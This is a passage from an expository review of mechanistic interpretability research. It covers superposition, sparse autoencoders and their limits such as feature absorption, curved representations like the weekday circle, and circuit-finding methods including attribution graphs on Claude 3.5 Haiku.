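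The same layer is easy to describe using its three directions, each of which represents one feature. The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. A layer in superposition can therefore still be decomposed into directions, even though it can't give each feature its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues propose that a real network may be a noisy approximation of a much larger, imaginary network with a separate neuron for every feature. If so, the parts worth studying would be the larger network's neurons.

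These parts would still not be fully independent. In this layout, removing everything in the layer that lies along the first feature's direction is the same as ablating the first neuron, so it would weaken the other two features as well. To delete only the first feature, a researcher would have to estimate how active it was and subtract just that much of its direction.

Overlap also makes the connections between features harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron in the next layer should respond to the first feature, so its input weights are w₁. Taking the dot product of these weights with each of the three feature directions gives connection strengths of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Someone studying the weights might conclude that the network uses the second and third features to inhibit this neuron, but the negative connections are only a side effect of the three features sharing two dimensions. Olah,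 Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, have come to believe that such weights are a central obstacle to moving from explaining a network's response to one example to explaining how it works in general. So even with a complete list of feature directions, researchers might not be able to read the whole network's organisation directly from its weights.

Storing features in superposition is also easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can calculate the absolute values of features in superposition. But Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

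### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes superposition as a widely accepted explanation of polysemanticity. Some other explanations do not require a network to have more features than neurons.

A network may use directions that don't line up with its neurons. In the layer whose two neurons hold a + b and a − b, each neuron responds to both a and b, but the directions for a and b are at right angles and do not interfere. Rotating a representation changes what each neuron responds to but leaves the angles between directions unchanged. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and by how well a decoder can recover the features.

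Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident, even when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own (Lecomte et al., 2024). Because the weights start at random values, several features can begin closest to the same neuron. They may stay together if training favours having few active neurons or adds noise to the neurons' activations. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated accidental sharing in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

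Scherlis and colleagues (2022) offer an account of which features share neurons, and it is closer to an extension of superposition than a rival. In their model of how a network should divide its limited dimensions, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Sharing is worthwhile only if a feature's distribution has a *kurtosis* above 3, meaning that it takes extreme values more often than a bell curve does. For a feature that is either present or absent, and absent from most inputs, the condition is met only if it is present in fewer than about 21 per cent of them. The threshold is specific to the model's error measure, but it explains why sparse features are good candidates for sharing.

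These accounts can all be true of the same network, but they have different consequences for decomposition. If the feature directions are only rotated relative to the neurons, a researcher can separate them completely once she has found them. If features share a neuron by accident, training from a different random initialisation might have kept them apart. With superposition, some overlap remains as long as the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

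### Does superposition occur in real models?

The toy networks prove that superposition can arise from ordinary training. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that it also arises in large models by comparing the toy results with earlier observations of other networks. Both kinds of network contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as clean ones. The toy model also predicts more polysemanticity where features are rarer. This fits the first MLP layer of language models, whose neurons are often extremely polysemantic and may well detect very rare features. The comparison is only indirect evidence, since accidental sharing also produces a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues are much less confident that the geometric arrangements will also appear in real models.

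Shi and colleagues discuss work from 2025 in which researchers looked for other signs in *scaling laws*, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as the model gets bigger. If a layer with m dimensions represents far more than m features, the average squared overlap between the features' directions is about 1/m, so doubling the layer's width halves the overlap. In some toy models, the error should fall at the same rate. Data from language models fit this prediction, but Shi and colleagues say that the mechanism behind the connection is still unproven.

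Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that features that tend to occur together, unlike those in the original experiments, can help the network reconstruct one another instead of interfering. Their toy models arranged such features in clusters and rings, which resemble structures reported in language models. Features in superposition therefore don't always have to occur separately. Whether they must depends on the signs of their overlaps and on which combinations are common.

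Other results make the number of features uncertain. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models represent some concepts in several dimensions and some quantities along a curve. If one feature can be a whole ring or curve, assigning a separate direction to each point on it would greatly overestimate the number of features.

Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. A decisive test would have to show that a layer contains more recoverable features than dimensions. This is easy in a toy model, because its designers chose the features and can read their directions from W. In a trained language model, researchers must first propose the features and then estimate their directions. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network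 trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. But as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove that superposition is present.

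## Can features serve as the parts?

In the layer with three features and two neurons, each feature was represented by its own direction, and neither neuron had a separate function. A large language model might be decomposable in the same way, with directions as its parts. For this to work, the model's activations must be made up of such directions, and researchers must be able to find them without knowing the features in advance.

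### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a layer's activation vector is a sum of vectors that each stand for one feature of the input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version. If the input contains the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and the network has a vector cᵢ for each concept Cᵢ, the activation is

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

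*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence for this. The difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. Intervening on the activations can change an output from false to truthful. *Linear probes*, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, can detect properties such as whether the output will be in French.

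If the hypothesis is true, each feature contributes the same vector whatever else is present. Removing a feature subtracts only that vector, so researchers could study features one at a time even when every neuron responds to many of them. However, the hypothesis covers only what a layer represents. The next layer can still combine features non-additively, as the exclusive-or network does with its inputs.

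The formula alone constrains very little, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors. The activation (4, 2) is 3 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), and also 4 × (1, 0) plus 2 × (0, 1). The hypothesis has content only if each feature keeps the same direction across inputs and the directions correspond to something. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the usual formulation is falsifiable. It concludes that claims about linear representation are well defined only for a specific model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

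*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates the weak claim that some features are approximately directions from the strong claim that all or nearly all are. Most of the evidence from individual concepts supports the weak claim, but a complete decomposition requires the strong one. It may also require the features to be sparse. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 linearly independent directions. If it represents more features than that, their directions cannot all be independent, although the few that are active on a given input still can be.

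### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations. The SAE has more hidden units, called *latents*, than the activations have dimensions, often 16 to 64 times as many. Each latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate may be poor.

The *encoder* converts an activation vector x into a list of latent activations f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

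Training pushes most of the numbers in f to zero, which makes f a *sparse code*. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

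The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Neither term specifies which features the SAE should learn.

The ideal penalty would count the active latents, but a count gives no gradient for training. The sum of the activations does, but it also makes them too small. Suppose x is a single feature of strength 1 and one latent has exactly the right direction. If that latent has activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Training could also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by making the decoder's directions longer and the activations smaller, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

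Later designs replace this penalty, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold below which it stays off, and penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient.

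### What SAEs find

Early SAEs, trained on small transformers, had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers later trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. To interpret a latent, they usually look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

A collection of interpretable latents could still miss most of what a layer represents, so researchers also measure reconstruction. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Four of them show the trend:

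| Latents | Average number active | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

To calculate the loss recovered, researchers run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. A score of 100 per cent means that the model predicts text as well as before, and 0 per cent means that it does as badly as it would with the activations set to zero. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model's predictions so badly that a high percentage can hide a noticeable loss. Larger SAEs also bring diminishing returns. Doubling the number of latents from 768 to 1,536 reduced the error by 0.50, but doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced the error by only 0.07.

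Interventions test whether the model uses what the latents represent. In a test called RAVEL, researchers start with a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit moves Paris to Japan but leaves its people speaking French. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured scores of about 0.72 to 0.74 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, where the score averages success at changing the target attribute and at preserving the others. Groups of latents can therefore support fairly selective edits. Steering a model by raising or lowering a single latent is often ineffective or brittle, according to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

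### Splitting and absorption

When researchers give an SAE more latents, a latent with a broad meaning often splits into several with narrower meanings. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. One small SAE had a single latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had one latent for letters in base64, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

Splitting doesn't have to be a problem, since "mathematics" and "algebra" can both be useful categories. *Feature absorption* is more serious, because it leaves a latent with exceptions unrelated to its apparent meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced it to the sparsity penalty.

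Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both to represent "short", at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between the directions can represent the same activation with a strength of √2, at a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours an SAE whose "starts with S" latent switches off for "short".

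Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, but the two features that were still independent were unaffected.

They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines the proportion of its detections that are correct with the proportion of S words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not respond to "short". Another latent, for variants of "short", pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction. It was about a fifth as well aligned with this direction as the main latent but about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to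 name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

A linear probe correctly classified "short" from the same activations. The model therefore represented the word's first letter in much the same way as it did for other S words, and the exception came from the SAE. The dependence was between two latents in the same SAE, but someone who took the latents to be the model's parts might have concluded that the model's S detector was sensitive to context.

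Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so making SAEs larger is unlikely to fix it. Newer designs, such as the Matryoshka SAE (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026), are meant to represent the hierarchy explicitly.

### No canonical list of latents

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true features of a model. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide further). They tested completeness and atomicity separately.

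To test completeness, they added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Adding a latent whose direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved that SAE's reconstruction, so the latent must carry information that the smaller SAE lacks. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

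Larger SAEs add missing features, but some of their latents also combine several latents from a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape using two at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so using only one. The larger set is sparser, so the sparsity penalty favours it, although "blue square" is less basic than "blue" and "square".

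To see how common such combinations are, they took an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE on the directions of those latents. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 units and used about four to describe each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's units and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Many latents are therefore partly combinations of simpler ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and this test doesn't show what the rest represents.

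Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the size of an SAE to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and experiments on SAEs of different sizes cannot settle whether a network has one correct decomposition. But their results do show that a latent's boundaries depend partly on how many other latents the researcher allowed.

### Would random networks and directions do as well?

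Since SAEs can produce latents with artificial boundaries, interpretable latents may not be evidence of parts that the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. These were language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. A language model then described each latent and predicted which words would activate it.

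In many settings, especially with larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. They were close to chance in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector. One explanation is that language consists of many rare elements, and a random network preserves enough of that structure for an SAE to find.

The latents still differed in kind, with those from trained networks responding to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those from random networks remained tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore found that a commonly used score cannot establish that latents reflect learning, but they did not find that trained and random networks contain the same features. Their results also conflict with an earlier experiment on chess, in which SAEs extracted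 far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in chess may not be rare in the way that words are.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This second version came close to ordinary SAEs. With JumpReLU, it explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE. With BatchTopK, it had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and matched or exceeded the ordinary SAE on RAVEL.

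These numbers are less damaging than they look, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that vector. That leaves a lot of room to learn. When the decoder's directions were fixed, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent and the RAVEL score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions does help. But SAEs with fixed random directions still matched ordinary SAEs in one test of whether a single latent could identify a concept such as the topic of a news story. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

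#### When researchers know the true features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations in which they knew every feature. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (the BatchTopK SAE found 3).

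In a second version, some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four types then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. They found the most common features and missed the rare ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the right parts have been found.

This test may be harder than the task SAEs face in a language model, because it has 20 active features for every 100 dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the researchers typically compared SAEs with 160 active latents, or about 7 for every 100 dimensions. However, their artificial features occurred independently, which should have made them easier to separate than real ones. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the activations contained enough information to recover them.

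### SAEs on practical tasks

If latents approximated a model's parts well, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting a particular kind of text. Korznikov and colleagues cite several disappointing results from 2025, including work by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind in which SAEs underperformed on downstream tasks. Chanin and colleagues' experiment on first letters shows the same weakness on a small scale. None of the released SAEs they tested on Gemma-2-2B had latents that matched the linear probes.

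Defenders of SAEs can reply that the comparison is unequal, because a probe learns from labelled examples of a known concept, while an SAE receives no labels. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Bhalla and colleagues mention an example in which an SAE helped identify candidate biomarkers that a model of gene regulation had learned. A tool can be useful for generating hypotheses without giving a reliable list of parts, but each hypothesis needs a separate test.

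Bhalla and colleagues also argue that many of the negative results come from treating each latent as a separate concept when several latents together describe one curved structure. Different SAEs might divide the same curve in different places, which would explain why two training runs produce different latents. Steering with one latent would push the activation off the curve, and a latent examined alone might have no clear meaning. This would account for some splitting and instability, but it does not explain why SAEs missed most of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where every feature was a single direction.

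### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known curved representation is of the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days around one circle and the months around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "What day is two days after Saturday?"

In an idealised version, Monday is at the point (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further round:

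| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Monday. Neither coordinate is enough by itself. The first has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, and it doesn't correspond to any concept a person would use. The smallest useful part is the whole plane that contains the circle.

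Bhalla and colleagues found similar curves for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. They propose extending the linear representation hypothesis so that each term in the sum can be a point on a curve or surface (a *manifold*) instead of a multiple of one direction. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight line from the origin.

An SAE can represent a circle with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the plane, so that their relative activations give the position on the circle. Or it can *tile* the circle with latents that each respond to one stretch of it, such as one latent per day. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, with many redundant latents for some stretches and overly fine divisions of others. They call this *dilution*. In their artificial data, SAEs represented the manifolds best when about four latents were active,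 the same number that the sparsity setting allowed in that test. Bhalla and colleagues could still recover the manifolds afterwards by looking for groups of latents that tended to occur together or to exclude one another.

#### A ring or seven separate points?

Drawing a circle through a model's representations of the seven days of the week does not prove that the model represents anything between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the day around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The change was smoother when they did the same at a late layer, which may help explain why other researchers had reported continuous effects.

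Gupta and colleagues found little sign that the gaps between days on the circle represent the time of day. Across 22 clock times, later times shifted the representation towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the hour by one or two. The gaps did not represent uncertainty between two days either, and they stayed largely empty across almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages.

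The steps might arise only because the days' names are separate tokens, since the model's scores for those tokens also varied as the representation moved. But when the researchers excluded words related to weekdays from the output, the steps became smaller and did not disappear. The evidence therefore favours seven states arranged in a circle, at least in this model and at this layer, which is a reason not to assume that every curve in activation space is a continuous part.

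### Larger parts, or a failed division?

Multi-dimensional features show that not every part is a single direction, but the network could still have separable parts. It could be nearly decomposable, with the two coordinates of the weekday circle as closely connected as two objects in one of the heat-exchanging pairs. The plane containing the circle is a good part if other features have little effect on it.

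Gupta and colleagues' measurements suggest that the representation of weekdays stays largely the same across contexts. Clock time varied almost entirely outside the weekday plane, and its main direction was at 88 degrees to that plane. Changing the context shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the circle, as one would expect if the context only added its own vector. A researcher could therefore describe the weekday part once and use that description in many contexts.

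Other findings fit this account less well. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites an experiment on small recurrent networks in which features were nested like the layers of an onion. The features did not lie in separate linear subspaces, so researchers could not isolate one by finding its subspace, however many dimensions they allowed.

If researchers merge every pair of features that interact, the parts will keep growing until only the whole layer is left. Larger parts are informative only if they remain much smaller than the layer, stay manageable in number, and keep the same structure in texts that researchers did not use to find them.

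### What SAEs leave unexplained

An SAE leaves a remainder, x − x̂, no matter how researchers group its latents. Engels and colleagues found that this remainder was far from random noise in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear calculation on the original activation predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the remainder's squared length. A similar calculation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the remainder itself, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

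A missing feature would leave a predictable remainder. Suppose an activation is 3u + 2v, where u and v are perpendicular directions, and the SAE has a latent for u but none for v. The remainder is 2v, which a linear calculation can recover exactly by measuring how far the activation points along v. As SAEs grow and learn more features, this part of the remainder should shrink, and Engels and colleagues found that it does.

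By contrast, the part that a linear calculation could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs became wider, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. New SAEs reconstructed this part less well than the linear part, and the latents they learned from it were less interpretable. It still mattered to the model, accounting for a share of the damage to predictions in proportion to its size.

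There are two possible explanations for this. The first is that the layer does consist of sparse features, but SAEs are poor at finding them, because the encoder has to choose the active latents in a single step and the sparsity penalty leads to absorption and missed features. The second is that part of the layer's activity is *dense*, meaning it involves many directions at once on nearly every input, so no small set of active parts could describe it. The researchers who first noticed that the error seemed to approach a fixed level as SAEs grew suspected something of this second kind.

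Neither the size of the remainder nor its linear predictability shows which of these readings is correct. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs left about 29 per cent of the variance unexplained even in artificial activations made only of sparse features. And if a layer carried dense activity in some dimensions that the SAE did not reconstruct, a linear calculation would recover that activity just as it recovered 2v.

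A more direct test is to improve the tool. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's directions but replaced its one-step encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This reduced the nonlinear part only slightly, so the one-step encoder is probably not the main cause. Using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. The directions could still be wrong, as they were in the artificial data. There would be strong evidence for the first reading if a better method found new directions that removed most of the remainder without using more active latents, and those directions had predictable effects on the model's behaviour.

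Researchers could also test the dense reading by adding known amounts of dense activity to artificial sparse features. If SAEs trained on purely sparse data left the same constant nonlinear part as in Gemma, researchers would not need to suppose that Gemma contains anything dense. If the constant part appeared only after the dense activity was added, and grew with it, the dense reading would become much more plausible. The artificial features would need realistic frequencies and correlations for a fair comparison.

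Even dense activity may have parts. Some SAE latents are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and some on more than half. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that many of these are genuine features, including some that track a token's position. Every token has a position, so a feature that represents it has to be active almost all the time, but it can still have its own direction and a clear function. Decomposition would face a serious problem if the dense activity were spread equally in every direction across many dimensions. Any set of perpendicular axes would then describe it equally well, so the activations alone would give no reason to prefer one division into parts. Researchers would have to look at what later layers do with the activity, since those layers might depend on only some of the directions.

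## Can a network's computation be divided into circuits?

If researchers had a complete and correct list of the features in every layer of a network, they would know what the network represents at each stage, but not how it gets from one stage to the next. They would have candidates for the parts of a mechanism, but would not know what operations those parts perform or how they are organised.

Some of the listed features might also play no part in the network's computation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, another person might read the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses it.

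A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation.

### What a circuit claim asserts

Anyone who proposes a circuit claims that certain parts of the network produce a behaviour and that the rest make little difference to it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets three criteria for testing such claims. All three use a measure of the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one.

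- *Faithfulness*: the circuit by itself, with everything else ablated, gets about the same score as the whole model.
- *Completeness*: the two scores stay close when researchers remove any set of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the model.
- *Minimality*: for every part, there is some set of other parts whose removal leaves a circuit in which this part makes a large difference.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If either of two parts of a model can produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful. But it is incomplete, because when a researcher removes that part from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still succeeds using the other part.

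Researchers can fully check completeness only in very small circuits. A circuit of 26 parts has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sets of parts to remove, so they test a sample or search for the worst cases.

### A circuit for clock arithmetic

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, then worked out the method it had learned.

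The network first turns each number *a* into points on a few circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Each circle has its own frequency, w = 2πk/113, where k is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round it. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of the two numbers to get those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

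Finally, the output layer scores each candidate answer *c* by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the frequencies *w*. The correct answer scores highest because it makes every cosine equal to 1, the maximum.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 has coordinates (0, −1) and 5 has coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87) for their sum, which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The scores for some of the candidates are:

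| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| Score with k = 5 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, but with two it scores at least 1 higher than every other candidate. On a clock with 113 hours, any single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so the network needs several. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five.

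Several kinds of evidence supported this account. The weights that convert numbers into vectors varied in waves at the expected frequencies, and most MLP neurons responded mainly to one frequency. Removing the key frequencies from the output ruined the network's performance, while removing everything else did no harm. The network therefore divides naturally by frequency. It does a separate calculation for each frequency, spread across many neurons, and adds the results at the end.

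#### Another way to add

Other networks learn a different algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Pizza and the method above the Clock.

A network that uses the Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle to get their midpoint. The midpoint for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 7 o'clock because 7 is half of 9 + 5. The midpoint for 8 and 6 lies in the same direction, while the midpoint for 1 and 1 is on the opposite side, at 1 o'clock. All pairs whose sum is 2 on the clock have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by determining which line the midpoint is on.

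This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the answers are 0 and 2. The network must then use other frequencies. The strength of its output at a given frequency therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The Clock's output does not, which is how Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally used the Pizza, while a network with ordinary attention was close to the Clock. Other networks used more complicated procedures or ran several algorithms in parallel.

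Both algorithms start by placing numbers on circles, so a researcher who had only a list of the first layer's features could not tell which one a network uses.

### Finding an indirect object

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and those later heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

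On average, the full model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. The circuit's margin was 0.46 smaller, or 87 per cent of the full model's. The circuit did less well on completeness. When the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the full model behave very differently from each other. The circuit also included heads that lower the score of the correct name and spare heads that take over when others fail.

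Wang and colleagues found a recognisable division of labour among a minority of the heads. But their explanation of what these heads do covers only one kind of sentence, and it leaves out what the MLPs contribute.

### Attribution graphs

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work, and attention heads are often too coarse to have a single function. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding circuits made of finer parts on any prompt.

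Some circuit analyses use a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active latents. A transcoder can therefore replace a step of the computation as well as describe a representation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with such a transcoder gives a *replacement model*.

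For a particular prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors as *error nodes* and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The total input to each latent is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, error nodes and input tokens. If an earlier latent has an activation of 2 and the connection has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. The *attribution graph* shows these contributions as lines between nodes. Pruning the graph usually removes about nine tenths of its nodes, while the share of behaviour it explains falls by only 20 per cent.

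#### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million latents and grouped related latents by hand.

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas latents also promote "Austin" directly. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the ones that promote the name of a capital. Suppressing the latents for capitals did the reverse.

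The researchers then took the latents for California from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt in place of those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the group of latents is a part with its own function, because it had the same effect in a prompt it did not come from. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, so the parts are not perfectly interchangeable.

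In another circuit, the model activated latents for possible final words, such as "rabbit", before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Changing these latents affected the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

#### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They point out that even their successful cases explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

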